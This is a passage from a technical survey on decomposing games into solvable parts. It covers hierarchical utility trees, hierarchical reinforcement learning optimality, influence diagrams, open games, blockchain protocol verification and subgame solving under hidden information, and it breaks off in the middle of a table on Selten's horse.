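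The formation game works like matching pennies, so both sides mix evenly in equilibrium. The expected cost is (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3 after an attack and (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1 after a defence.

| Top-level choice | Probability of winning | Expected cost of the formation game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Defend | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Explorers who solve the top level on its own payoffs attack, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. They then play the formation game perfectly and get 0.3, although defending would have given them 0.4. Every premise of the proof holds here. Both levels have an equilibrium, and each complete plan that the explorers use has a probability of 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. Attacking is also a dominant strategy at the top level. But the value of the whole game is 0.4, so the joined strategy has an exploitability of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

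As with stages, the remedy is to solve the lower level first and add its value to the upper level's payoffs. The explorers then compare 0.3 with 0.4 and defend. Leaving out the lower level would have been harmless if attacking had reduced the payoff by less than 0.1 more than defending did, but one can only know this by solving the lower level.

With this remedy, a solver working from the bottom up may need 1 + 4 + 36 = 41 tables, because the top level has four possible results and the second level has nine. Those tables have 256 entries in total, more than the 216 in the single table, although small tables are easier to solve. The solver must also put winning, energy and health on a common scale, which the tree doesn't need because it never adds them together. Using a separate table for each earlier result is correct only if both sides know that result before they choose again.

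Theorem 2 of Yang and Parasuraman concerns speed. It states that the tree finds the optimum more efficiently than solving the whole game at once. The proof writes the total work for a game of size ξ as

T(ξ) = a T(ξ/b) + G(ξ)

where the game splits into a sub-games of size ξ/b. However, the proof also uses G(ξ) for the work of solving the unsplit game. Since the formula adds further work to G(ξ), the total cannot be smaller than the work it is supposed to save. Solving 19 entries does take less work than solving 216, but the two calculations answer different questions, as the counterexample shows.

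Yang and Parasuraman applied the tree again in *Game-theoretic Utility Tree for Multi-Robot Cooperative Pursuit Strategy* (2022), where robots chase a target. Their machine learning paper *Bayesian Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) also splits a strategy into parts and multiplies their probabilities, but it trains every part on one shared estimate of how good the complete combination of actions is. If that estimate were accurate, losses in the formation game would count against attacking.

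According to *Hierarchical Needs-driven Agent Learning Systems* (2023), this training converges to an optimum for the combined parts. The result applies to a single learner, not to a game in which an opponent adapts to the learner.

### What the experiments measured

Yang and Parasuraman tested the tree in simulations with different numbers of explorers and aliens, and ran ten trials for each setting. The aliens were three times as powerful as the explorers in a fight but acted at random and did not cooperate.

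For comparison, Yang and Parasuraman took only the greedy decision rule from QMIX, a learning method for teams. Under this rule, each member takes the action that looks best from its own point of view. Each explorer used the explorers and aliens it could see to estimate the chance of winning, then attacked or defended against the alien with the lowest health. The table gives the share of trials that the explorers won.

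| Explorers against aliens | Tree, no communication | QMIX-style rule, partial communication | Tree, partial communication | Tree, full communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 30 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 25 against 25 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 against 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tree's best result is in the hardest setting, where it won 70% of trials and the QMIX-style rule won 50%. But the explorers using the tree could communicate with the whole team, while those using the rule could communicate only with neighbours. When both groups had partial communication, they won equally often. The difference is also small, since each method had only ten trials and the tree won seven to the rule's five. If the two methods were equally good and won 12 of the 20 trials between them, their totals would still differ by two or more wins about 65% of the time.

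In another experiment, the explorers could not see the aliens' energy or how much energy their attacks used, and had to estimate both from changes in health. With 20 explorers, the win rate fell from 70% to 30% against 30 aliens, and from 90% to between 40% and 50% against 25 aliens, depending on the method of estimation. Errors in the payoffs can therefore greatly reduce the win rate even if the solver finds the exact equilibrium of every table.

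Yang and Parasuraman also ran trials in the simulator of the Robotarium, a laboratory where researchers can control real robots remotely. They compared a two-level tree with a greedy rule that multiplied the values for winning and health and chose the best combination. They describe this rule as equivalent to a one-level tree, so the comparison is the study's closest test of splitting. With four explorers against three aliens, the tree won all ten trials and lost no explorers, while the greedy rule won nine and lost an average of two explorers per winning round. With a single explorer, the tree was not consistently better.

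The experiments give some evidence that the tree is a workable way to coordinate a team. They do not test whether its strategy is optimal, because no alien looked for a best reply to it. In a trial with obstacles, the aliens used the greedy rule but did not adapt to the explorers' strategy. A direct test would put the overall payoffs into the 216-entry table, calculate its value and measure how far the tree's strategy falls short of that value against a best reply.

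### Recursive, hierarchical and global optimality

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, have studied the same problem for a single decision-maker. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, splits a task into subtasks with their own policies, and separates three standards for the result:

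- A *globally optimal* policy earns the highest reward of all possible policies.
- A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest reward of all policies that fit the given split into subtasks.
- A *recursively optimal* policy is one in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

In Dietterich's taxi example, each action has a reward of −1 and delivering the passenger earns 20. The taxi starts one move away from the passenger, so fetching the passenger takes a move and a pickup and is worth −2. The delivery then takes seven moves and a putdown, so it is worth 20 − 8 = 12. At the top level, the decision to fetch the passenger is therefore worth −2 + 12 = 10, which includes the rewards both during the subtask and after it.

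By this standard, the decision to attack in the counterexample is not even recursively optimal, because the explorers ignore the cost of the lower level when they make the top-level choice. Solving each level on its own payoffs produces only a collection of myopic equilibria. Adding the lower level's value to the upper level makes the result recursively optimal. In the counterexample, this also makes it globally optimal, because the formation game is the last decision and its costs are complete.

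A recursively optimal policy can still be poor if a lower level doesn't account for what comes after it. Dietterich describes a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room in as few moves as possible. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. If both doors count as equally good for the subtask "leave the room", the robot always goes to the nearer door. A robot three moves from the lower door and five from the upper would take 3 + 6 = 9 moves instead of 5 + 2 = 7.

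Giving the exits their true values, −2 and −6, fixes this, because the best policy for each room is then also the best for the whole maze. But finding these values requires solving the next room first, and in larger problems the values of different subtasks may depend on each other. Dean and Lin showed in 1995 that one can start with guesses, solve the subtasks, update the guesses and repeat until the result is hierarchically optimal. Dietterich notes that this is not always faster than solving the problem without splitting it.

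Dietterich therefore settled for recursive optimality, which allows a program to learn each subtask once and use it in several places. The MAXQ-0 learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy if the subtasks have no extra rewards of their own and learning meets some standard conditions. Dietterich also had to set a rule for breaking ties, because two policies can be equally good for a subtask but leave the robot in different places, which changes the problem for the level above.

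A further loss comes from finishing every subtask once it has begun. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured this loss in a small grid where each step lowers the score by 1 and chance affects some moves. A program that always finished its subtasks, using the best policy for that rule, scored −12. Letting it reconsider its choice at every step raised the score to −11, and learning a new policy suited to reconsidering raised it to −8. With the new policy but no reconsidering, the program scored −14, so the best policy for a program that reconsiders at every step can do worse than another policy when the program must finish each subtask.

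Liu and Jing prove that if such a program has only two levels, switching to reconsidering at every step never lowers its score. With more levels, the switch can lower the score unless the upper level can choose all the options available to the levels below it.

### Options in competitive games

In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a small policy that a program can choose as if it were a single action, such as "go to the next room". It has rules for where it can start and when it ends. Options are harder to use when there is an opponent. Guan, Afshari and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Decompositions of Stochastic Pursuit-Evasion Games*, point out that reaching a subgoal depends on where both players are, and a position that suits one may not suit the other. They add that general results for competitive games are still lacking.

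There is a proof for games in which the opponent chooses only the order of the subtasks. In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) consider a small racing car that must drive on any track built from five kinds of segment. The car has one policy for each kind, and an imagined opponent picks each next segment when the car finishes the last. If each policy aims only to finish its own segment, the car may leave a bend facing a wall.

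Their algorithm repeatedly improves a guess of the values, as Shapley's method does. In each round it solves every segment separately, using the value of the worst next segment as the value of the car's final position. Suppose leaving a bend fast earns 5 and leaving it slowly earns 4, while the worst next segment is worth 1 after a fast exit and 6 after a slow one. Without discounting, the slow exit is better, because it totals 4 + 6 = 10 and the fast exit totals 5 + 1 = 6.

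Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the values converge to those of the whole game when there are finitely many positions and the game discounts later rewards. The segments can be solved in parallel, and each round needs only an approximate solution. The proof depends on the opponent moving only between segments and on the car knowing its position and current segment. The problem therefore resembles a split by stage with visible moves, where the exit values are the continuation values.

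Guan and colleagues studied a harder case, in which both players move at the same time throughout. A pursuer chases an evader through a grid of rooms. While they are in separate rooms, they play an upper game in which each chooses a neighbouring room to move to. When they meet in a room, they play a local game, moving square by square. Guan and colleagues solved the local games first and used their values as rewards in the upper game.

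On a map of 36 rooms, the split reduced the computing time from 10.4 hours to 75 minutes. Against an evader playing an equilibrium strategy for the whole game, a pursuer using the split strategy took an average of 28.18 steps to capture the evader, compared with 25.85 for an equilibrium pursuer, a loss of 9%. On the smallest map, which had four rooms, the loss was 22% and the split was also slower to compute. Each average comes from 2,000 games, so these figures are much more reliable than those for the explorers and aliens.

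Guan and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. The upper game records only which room each player is in, so the pursuer sometimes takes a detour to block an escape when the evader is too far from a door to use it. In one example, capture took thirteen steps instead of seven because of this. The pursuer also cannot change its choice of room until one of the players moves to another room.

The local games also leave out a continuation value. They give the pursuer 1 for a capture, discounted for delay, and 0 if the evader escapes, even though the chase then continues elsewhere. Escaping through a door near a dead end therefore counts the same as escaping into the open, just as both doors counted the same for Dietterich's robot. Guan and colleagues left bounding the total loss to future work.

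Even an exact solution of the upper game can mislead if that game limits the players' options. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) studies two-player zero-sum games in which a simplified model removes some of the players' actions or hides some of their information. It proves that if the model restricts only one player, giving that player more choices never makes their equilibrium strategy more exploitable.

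*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) notes that in this one-sided case, the equilibrium strategy is also the least exploitable one the restricted player can use. In a game with an opponent, this is the counterpart of hierarchical optimality. However, a model with an unrestricted opponent is often too large to solve.

The guarantee disappears if the model restricts both players. Waugh and colleagues calculated exact results for Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. When both players had a simplified view that grouped jacks with queens, the first player's strategy had an exploitability of 272.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Giving the first player full information while the opponent kept the simplified view raised this to 348.9. The better-informed player had learned to beat an opponent who could not use all the information in the real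 game. Waugh and colleagues found similar reversals when they restricted the players' actions, as a fixed set of options does.

A program can also add options as it runs. The method in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) keeps a coarse game tree in which a whole policy counts as a single action. It searches for best responses in a simulator of the full game, beyond the options already in the tree, and adds them to the tree as new actions.

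## Finding the parts that can be solved alone

The splits described so far follow an order that someone chose in advance, such as rounds, levels of command or rooms. One can also work out from a game's structure which decisions depend on which. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced a type of diagram for doing this.

### Influence diagrams

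Where a game tree has a position for every history, a *multi-agent influence diagram* has one node for every variable, with arrows between them. There are three kinds of node:

- A *chance node* is an event whose probabilities depend only on the nodes with arrows into it.
- A *decision node* is a choice by one player. The arrows into it come from everything the player knows when choosing.
- A *utility node* is a payoff to one player, which depends on the nodes with arrows into it.

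A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows into it. A *decision rule* for a decision node gives a lottery over the player's options for each combination of its parents' values. A player's strategy consists of one decision rule for each of their decisions.

In an example from Koller and Milch, Alice wants to build a patio, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks the view of the ocean. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot see whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick and can pay a tree doctor to make it less likely to die. Alice then decides whether to build the patio. She knows whether the doctor came but cannot see how healthy the tree is.

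Diagrams can be much smaller than game trees. Suppose 20 landowners along a new road each have some private information about their plot and decide what to build. Each sees only what stands on the two plots just north of theirs. The diagram needs 20 chance nodes and 20 decision nodes, plus the payoffs, and no decision has more than three parents. If every node has two possible values, the game tree has 2⁴⁰ endings, or about a trillion. But if different moves lead to very different continuations, a simple diagram can be larger than the tree.

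### When one decision relies on another

A decision D *strategically relies on* a decision D′ if changing only the rule at D′ can make an optimal rule at D no longer optimal. Alice's decision whether to poison the tree relies on Bob's decision whether to call a doctor, because poisoning the tree is less useful if he will call one. Bob's decision does not rely on Alice's, because once he knows that the tree is sick, the cause makes no difference to its chances of survival.

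Koller and Milch give a test for this that uses only the arrows:

1. Add an extra node with an arrow into D′. It represents the choice of rule at D′.
2. Treat D and its parents as known.
3. Look for an open path from the extra node to a payoff of D's player that D can affect. The path may follow arrows in either direction.

A known node usually blocks any path through it. But a node where two arrows of the path meet head to head blocks the path unless that node, or something it affects, is known. This is because two unrelated causes become related once we observe their common effect.

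Koller and Milch use a card game to show why the exception matters. Player 1 sees a card and decides whether to bet. Player 2 sees the bet but not the card, and then decides whether to bet too. One path runs from the extra node to player 1's bet, back to the card, and on to player 2's payoff. Two arrows meet at player 1's bet, which player 2 knows, so the path is open. Player 2 therefore needs to know player 1's rule as well as the bet, because what player 2 can infer about the card from the bet depends on how often player 1 bluffs. If player 2 could also see the card, the path would be blocked and player 2 would not need to know the rule.

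Even when two players move at the same time, player 1's decision can be solved first if player 2's move does not affect player 1's payoff.

If the test finds no open path, D does not rely on D′, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If it finds one, D relies on D′ for some probabilities and payoffs on the same diagram, but perhaps not for those in the game at hand. A split based on the test is therefore always valid, but the test can miss splits that depend on particular probabilities or payoffs. The time to test all pairs of decisions grows with the square of the number of nodes.

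### Solving in order of dependence

The *relevance graph* has an arrow from each decision to every decision it relies on. As in a network of sub-games, the solver has to solve each strongly connected component as a whole, starting with one that relies on nothing outside it. The solver then turns the solved decisions into chance nodes with the equilibrium probabilities and moves on to the components that rely on those decisions.

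In the patio example, Bob's decision is solved first, since he cares about his tree and not about the patio. The patio decision is next, because Alice can learn something about the tree from a doctor's visit only if she knows when Bob would call one. The poisoning decision is solved last. Ordinary backward induction would start with the patio decision, which is made last.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method always produces a subgame perfect equilibrium if no player's own decisions rely on each other in a loop. Players with perfect recall always meet this condition, and some players who forget things also meet it. Without the condition, a subgame perfect equilibrium may not exist. In one counterexample, a player has to use a single lottery to coordinate two decisions. The lottery creates a link between them that the diagram does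 not show, so another player's decision depends on a part of the game that had seemed irrelevant.

### Subgames that the tree does not show

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, define a subgame for these diagrams, here called a *diagram subgame*. It is a set of nodes that meets two conditions:

- If the set contains two nodes, it also contains every node on any path of arrows leading from one to the other.
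- If the set contains a decision, it also contains every node whose rule or probabilities matter to that decision according to the test.

The nodes outside the set take fixed values, so one set can give several subgames, one for each relevant combination of values.

One of their examples has a chance node and two players with one decision each. Player 2 cannot observe the chance event, so the game tree has no proper subgame, but the diagram has four subgames besides the whole game. To see how this is possible, suppose a farmer's soil is wet or dry with equal probability. The farmer sees the soil and plants rice or wheat. The farmer gets 3 for planting rice on wet soil or wheat on dry soil, and 1 otherwise. A miller sees the crop but not the soil, and sets up a rice mill or a wheat mill. The miller gets 2 if the mill suits the crop and 0 otherwise.

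In the tree, the part that follows "wet" is not a proper subgame, because a miller who sees rice cannot tell whether the soil was wet or dry. In the diagram, the following parts can each be solved alone:

| Nodes in the part | Fixed from outside | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's decision and payoff | Crop | Choose the mill that suits the crop, for 2 instead of 0 |
| Farmer's decision and payoff | Soil | Plant the crop that suits the soil, for 3 instead of 1 |
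| Soil, farmer's decision and payoff | Nothing | The same rule, with an expected payoff of 3 |
| Both decisions and both payoffs | Soil | Both rules together, for 3 and 2 |

The miller can ignore the soil because it affects the miller's payoff only through the crop, which the miller sees. The farmer can ignore the mill, even though the miller chooses it later. The two rules can therefore be solved in either order, and together they form an equilibrium of the whole game. Unlike a diagram subgame, a proper subgame of a tree must contain everything that follows its first position.

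Extra subgames also rule out more empty threats. Hammond and colleagues describe a worker, either hard-working or lazy, who decides whether to go to university before applying for a job. The firm sees only the worker's education. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. If a share q of graduates are hard-working, hiring a graduate is worth 3q − 2(1 − q) and rejecting one is worth −q, so the firm should hire graduates if q is above 1/3. But q depends on how each type of worker decides about university, and that depends on whom the firm hires, so neither decision can be solved first.

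In the 2023 version, Hammond and colleagues change the example so that the firm cares only about education. The tree still has no proper subgame, but the firm's decision is now a diagram subgame. Suppose hiring a graduate is worth 3 to the firm, hiring anyone else −2, and rejecting an applicant 0. If the firm plans to reject everyone, the worker does best to skip university, and the firm then does best to reject the worker. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, which is also subgame perfect in the tree. Subgame perfection in the diagram rules them out, because the firm would gain 3 by hiring if it met a graduate.

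### The independent parts depend on the solution concept

If the aim is only a Nash equilibrium, the firm's decision in the changed example is no longer independent, because its set of best rules depends on the worker's rule. If no worker goes to university, the firm never uses its rule for graduates, so any such rule is a best reply. Once some workers go, the firm's only best reply is to hire the graduates.

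Hammond and colleagues use different tests for different solution concepts. For subgame perfect equilibrium, they use Koller and Milch's test, extended to chance and utility nodes. For best replies in the ordinary Nash sense, a node also matters if it can affect what the player observes before choosing. Under this test, there are more dependencies, so fewer parts can be solved alone. Solving the parts for subgame perfection and joining them still gives a Nash equilibrium, but this may miss other Nash equilibria.

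### How much time the split saves

Hammond and colleagues measured the time saved in a game where everyone chooses heads or tails at once. The first player gets 1 if all players choose heads and 0 otherwise. The others form pairs, and each pair plays matching pennies. The game tree has no proper subgame, so a solver must handle all the players together. In the diagram, each pair is a separate subgame, solved when both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. The first player's best reply is then to choose heads. With nine players, this earns the payoff of 1 with probability 1/256.

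Both methods were timed with one to nine players, and the times were averaged over seven runs. With nine players, the diagram method was about a thousand times faster. The game suits this method unusually well because the pairs are independent of each other. If a diagram has no smaller subgames, both methods take about the same time.

### Describing a part by its best replies

When two parts rely on each other, neither has a solution that one can compute first and pass on. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, join such parts by recording how each would respond to anything the rest of the game might do. They call a part described in this way an *open game*. It has four components:

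- a set of strategies for the players in the part
- a *play function*, which gives their moves for each strategy and each observation
- a *coplay function*, which gives the value that the part returns to earlier parts, as a continuation value does
- a *best-response function*, which gives the best replies in every possible context

A *context* consists of what happened before the part begins and a function that gives the payoffs for each way the part can end. For a single decision by one player, the best-response function is "choose the option with the highest payoff", whatever the payoffs are.

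*Bayesian open games* (2019) gives the rule for joining two parts played in sequence. Let p be the past and k the function for future payoffs. Let σ be a strategy for part 1 and τ a strategy for part 2. Then

B[p, k](σ, τ) = B₁[p, k ∘ P₂(τ)](σ) × B₂[P₁(σ) ∘ p, k](τ)

Here B stands for best replies, P for play, and ∘ means the step on its right comes first. The play in part 1 must be a best reply when its future consists of part 2 played with τ. The play in part 2 must be a best reply when its past includes part 1 played with σ. The × means both conditions must hold.

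The small tree from the section on backward induction shows why storing one solution is not enough. Player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 then replies. If player 2 plans C after A and F after B, player 1 gets 1 from A and 0 from B, so A is best. If player 2 plans C after A and E after B, player 1 gets 1 from A and 2 from B, so B is best. A stored answer of "A" would be wrong in the second context, but the rule "choose the higher payoff" is right in both. B with C and E breaks this rule because player 2 would get 8 from F after B and only 4 from E. A with C and F satisfies it.

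Ghani and colleagues point out that one also cannot replace a group of players with a single player who wants the best result for the group. For example, given the immediate payoffs of the maintenance job, a single player choosing for both parties would pick high effort, but the two parties pick low effort when they choose separately.

Joined open games have the same Nash equilibria as the original game. These include equilibria that rest on empty threats, because the equilibrium rule checks only replies to what actually happens. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) instead requires subgame perfection when it joins the two stages of a market-entry game. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) extends open games to approximate equilibria. It notes that an older way of joining games in sequence took the first game's payoffs as given, whereas in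 an open game they come from what follows.

The drawback is that a part has infinitely many possible contexts, so its best replies can be recorded briefly only if they follow a simple rule. The formula also only checks whether given strategies form an equilibrium, and doesn't find them.

### What to record about a protocol

A shorter record is enough if one wants to answer only a few specific questions about the whole game. Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, apply this idea to blockchain protocols, which they model as games with visible moves. They pick the sequence of moves that the protocol intends, the *honest* play, and check three main properties:

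- *Weak immunity*: honest players never end up with a negative payoff, whatever the others do.
- *Collusion resilience*: no group short of all the players can increase its total payoff by deviating from honest play.
- *Practicality*: honest play is still the outcome if all players maximise their own payoffs at every position.

Labelling each sub-game "secure" or "insecure" is not enough to determine whether the whole game is secure. Suppose a newcomer can stay out of a market, which gives the newcomer 0 and an established company a profit of p. If the newcomer enters, the company can share the market, for p/2 each, or start a price war that costs each of them a. Honest play is to stay out. The sub-game after entry is not weakly immune, because a price war would harm the newcomer. Passing "insecure" up the tree would label the whole game insecure, even though an honest newcomer never enters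 and so cannot lose anything.

Bocevska and colleagues prove that one needs instead to record the players for whom weak immunity holds, the groups against which collusion resilience holds, and, for practicality, the set of payoffs that can result from self-interested play. If the sub-game lies on the honest path, it is enough to record whether honest play survives there.

| Property | Record for the sub-game after entry | Result for the whole game |
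|---|---|---|
| Weak immunity | Holds for the company but not for the newcomer | Holds |
| Collusion resilience | Holds against either one deviating | Holds |
| Practicality | Self-interested play gives p/2 to each | Fails, because the newcomer prefers p/2 to 0 |

The results for collusion resilience and practicality differ because the threat of a price war counts under collusion resilience, even though carrying it out would hurt the company too. As with influence diagrams, the standard for the whole determines what one needs to know about each part.

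Bocevska and colleagues built this method into a program, CheckMate2.0, and compared it with CheckMate, an earlier program that analyses the whole tree at once.

| Game | Positions | Property | Split | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 549,946 | Weak immunity | 5.3 seconds | 255 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe | 549,946 | Practicality | 36.5 seconds | No result after 8 hours |
| Three-player routing | 21,688 | Practicality | 33.2 seconds | 34.7 seconds |
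| Closing | 221 | Practicality | 2.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

Part of the saving comes from skipping positions. For weak immunity in tic-tac-toe, the new program visited only 18,026 of them. But for practicality it visited every position and still finished in under a minute, so the saving there must come from replacing one huge logical problem with many small ones.

Splitting was slower in the Closing game. The programs treat payoffs as symbols such as p and a, and when the new program cannot determine which of two payoffs is larger, it has to consider both cases. As a result, it called the logic solver 38,220 times, while the old program called it once.

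The method also makes it possible to analyse games that are too large to store. A four-player version of the routing protocol has 144,342,306 positions, too many to fit in 200 gigabytes of disk space. The protocol's unlocking phase accounts for 1,440 sub-games. Bocevska and colleagues analysed each one as they generated it, kept the record and deleted the sub-game. The remaining tree had 1,836 nodes and took up about 60 megabytes. Analysing this tree showed that the protocol lacks all three properties, although honest players can lose only negligible amounts, such as the cost of a delay.

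## Why backward induction fails when information is hidden

Backward induction replaces each position with its value and then solves the move before it. This works only if the position has a value of its own. When players have hidden information, a position's value can depend on moves a player made in secret, and even on options a player turned down.

### Solving each position separately

Suppose one player hides in place 1 or place 2, and the other searches one of them without seeing the choice. If the search misses, the searcher pays the hider 1. If it succeeds, nobody pays.

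Backward induction would start with the search. The best move is to search whichever place the hider is in, 1 or 2, so both positions are worth 0 to the hider. The whole game then seems to be worth 0, and the hider seems to have no reason to prefer one place to the other.

But the searcher can't carry out this plan. The two positions form one information set, so the searcher has to use the same lottery at both. If the hider picks place 1 with probability p, a search of place 1 misses with probability 1 − p and a search of place 2 misses with probability p. The hider can therefore guarantee the smaller of these two probabilities, which is largest when p is 1/2. If the searcher also picks each place with probability 1/2, the hider can't do better than 1/2, so the true value of the game is 1/2.

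The mistake affects the strategy as well as the value. Since both places seem to be worth 0, a solver may return "always hide in place 1". A searcher who knows this always finds the hider, so the strategy has an exploitability of 1/2.

Now suppose the hider gains 3 instead of 1 when the searcher misses him in place 2. Solved separately, both positions are still worth 0. In the real game, the hider should choose place 1 with probability 3/4. The searcher then loses 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 on average by searching place 1, and 3/4 × 1 = 3/4 by searching place 2. The right strategy depends on the payoffs for a miss, but these are never used when each position is solved separately, because the searcher is then assumed never to miss.

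The answer of 0 would be correct if the searcher saw where the hider went. Extra information cannot hurt the searcher in a two-player zero-sum game, so the hider can still get at least 0 when the searcher cannot see. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) explain in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that backward induction fails in general because different late parts of a game can contain positions from the same information set, so one cannot solve them independently.

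### Too many solutions when the trunk is fixed

The obvious correction is to keep every information set whole. A *public sub-game* is a set of positions, together with everything that can follow them, such that every player can tell positions inside it from positions outside it. In poker, the bets so far and the face-up cards usually determine a public sub-game, which includes every possible combination of hidden cards. The hiding game has a public sub-game that starts at both of the searcher's positions.

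Because a public sub-game can start at several positions, a solver needs the probability of each one. The simplest method takes the strategies for the trunk as given, calculates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, and then solves the sub-game. In the hiding game, if the hider chooses each place half the time, this method gives the correct value of 1/2. But either search misses half the time, so every way of searching is a solution, including "always search place 1". A hider who knows the searcher will do that can hide in place 2 every time and get 1 instead of 1/2.

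Burch and colleagues show the same failure in rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 chooses each hand with equal probability in the trunk and has no moves in the sub-game. Every hand then gives player 2 an average payoff of 0, so "always rock" is an equilibrium strategy for the sub-game, although it loses every round if player 1 switches to paper.

One can detect the problem by computing player 1's payoff from deliberately choosing each hand. Against the even mix, rock, paper and scissors each earn 0. Against "always rock", rock earns 0, paper earns 1 and scissors earns −1. These payoffs are player 1's counterfactual values, and the repair in the next section works by preventing the opponent's counterfactual values from rising.

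Ganzfried and Sandholm use the same game to prove their Proposition 1, that solving a late part of a game in this way can produce strategies that are not an equilibrium, even if the whole game has only one equilibrium and only one such part. This rules out two simpler explanations for the failure. The solver can't have used one equilibrium for the trunk and a different one for the sub-game, and there are no other sub-games whose solutions could have failed to balance this one. Both the trunk and the sub-game in rock-paper-scissors also have exact solutions.

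Kuhn's decomposition theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the sub-game to start at a single position that all players know. Here player 2's best reply depends on how often player 1 chooses each hand, and player 1 can change that without player 2 noticing.

### Options that the opponent turned down

Rock-paper-scissors consists only of the trunk and the sub-game. In a game where the opponent could have avoided the sub-game, the sub-game's solution can also depend on what they would have received elsewhere. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a game called Coin Toss.

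A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees the result. Player 1 can sell the coin or play on. Selling gives player 1 a payoff of 0.50 if the coin landed heads and −0.50 if it landed tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 then gets −1 if the guess is correct and 1 if it is wrong. The game is zero-sum, so player 2 wants to keep player 1's payoff low.

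Let p be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. With a heads coin, playing on pays player 1 (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average. With a tails coin, it pays 2p − 1. Player 1 picks the better of selling and playing on in each case, so the average payoff is

½ × max(0.5, 1 − 2p) + ½ × max(−0.5, 2p − 1)

If player 2 guesses heads with probability p below 1/4, player 1 does best to play on with heads and sell tails, which gives an average of 1/4 − p. If p is above 1/4, player 1 does best to sell heads and play on with tails, which gives an average of p − 1/4. Player 2 should therefore guess heads with probability 1/4 and tails with probability 3/4, which holds player 1 to an average of 0. Player 2 cannot do better, because player 1 can average 0 by always selling.

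If the prices are reversed, so that selling a heads coin loses 0.50 and selling a tails coin earns 0.50, then by the same calculation the best strategy is to guess heads with probability 3/4.

| Probability of guessing heads | Player 1's average payoff if heads sells for 0.50 and tails for −0.50 | Player 1's average payoff if the prices are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.50 |
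| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The sub-game in which player 2 guesses has the same positions, moves and payoffs in both versions, and player 2 reaches it only if player 1 has not sold the coin. The sale price still affects how player 2 should guess, because player 1 compares it with the payoff from playing on. When heads sells for a high price, player 1 can do well by selling a heads coin, so player 2 doesn't need to guess heads often. Player 2 has more reason to guess tails, because otherwise player 1 would play on with every tails coin.

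Knowing player 1's strategy in the trunk doesn't fix this. If player 1 plays on equally often with heads and tails, player 2 faces even odds and every guess earns 0, as in rock-paper-scissors. The sub-game therefore gives no reason to choose a probability of 1/4 over any other.

If the odds are not even, the method gives a definite answer, but that answer can be worse than the strategy it replaces. Brown and Sandholm start from a deliberately poor *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game that a program computes in advance and refines during play. In this blueprint, player 1 plays on 3/4 of the time when the coin is heads and 1/2 of the time when it is tails. When player 2 has to guess, the coin is therefore heads with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 3/5, so the solver always guesses heads.

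Under the blueprint, player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1. Player 1 can then get 0.50 on average by selling heads and playing on with tails. If player 2 instead always guesses heads, which is the exact solution of the sub-game, the same plan gets 0.75. Replacing the blueprint with this solution therefore raises player 2's exploitability from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the blueprint forfeits a quarter of the time. Brown and Sandholm call this method *unsafe* because it can increase exploitability.

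### When the only proper subgame is the whole game

None of these games has a subgame smaller than the whole game. Subgame perfection therefore rules out none of their Nash equilibria, even when one relies on a plainly empty threat. Hillas and Kohlberg, in a survey of equilibrium concepts, show that a small change is enough to cause this.

Their first game works like the chain-store game. Player 1 can stop, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 5, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can cooperate, which gives them 4 and 1 respectively, or refuse, which gives both 0. As before, subgame perfection rules out the threat to refuse.

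Suppose player 1 also has a second way to continue, which player 2 cannot tell from the first. The payoffs are the same as for the first, except that player 1 gets 5 instead of 4 if player 2 cooperates. Player 2's two decision positions are now in one information set, so neither starts a proper subgame. The equilibrium with the threat becomes subgame perfect, although player 2 would still do better to cooperate at either position.

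Selten used a game with three players to show the problem. It is now known as *Selten's horse*, and each player has one decision in it:

- Player 1 hands the game to player 3 or passes it to player 2.
- Player 2, if reached, hands the game to player 3 or ends it.
- Player 3, if reached, chooses left or right without knowing who handed over the game.

| How play goes | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
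|---|---|
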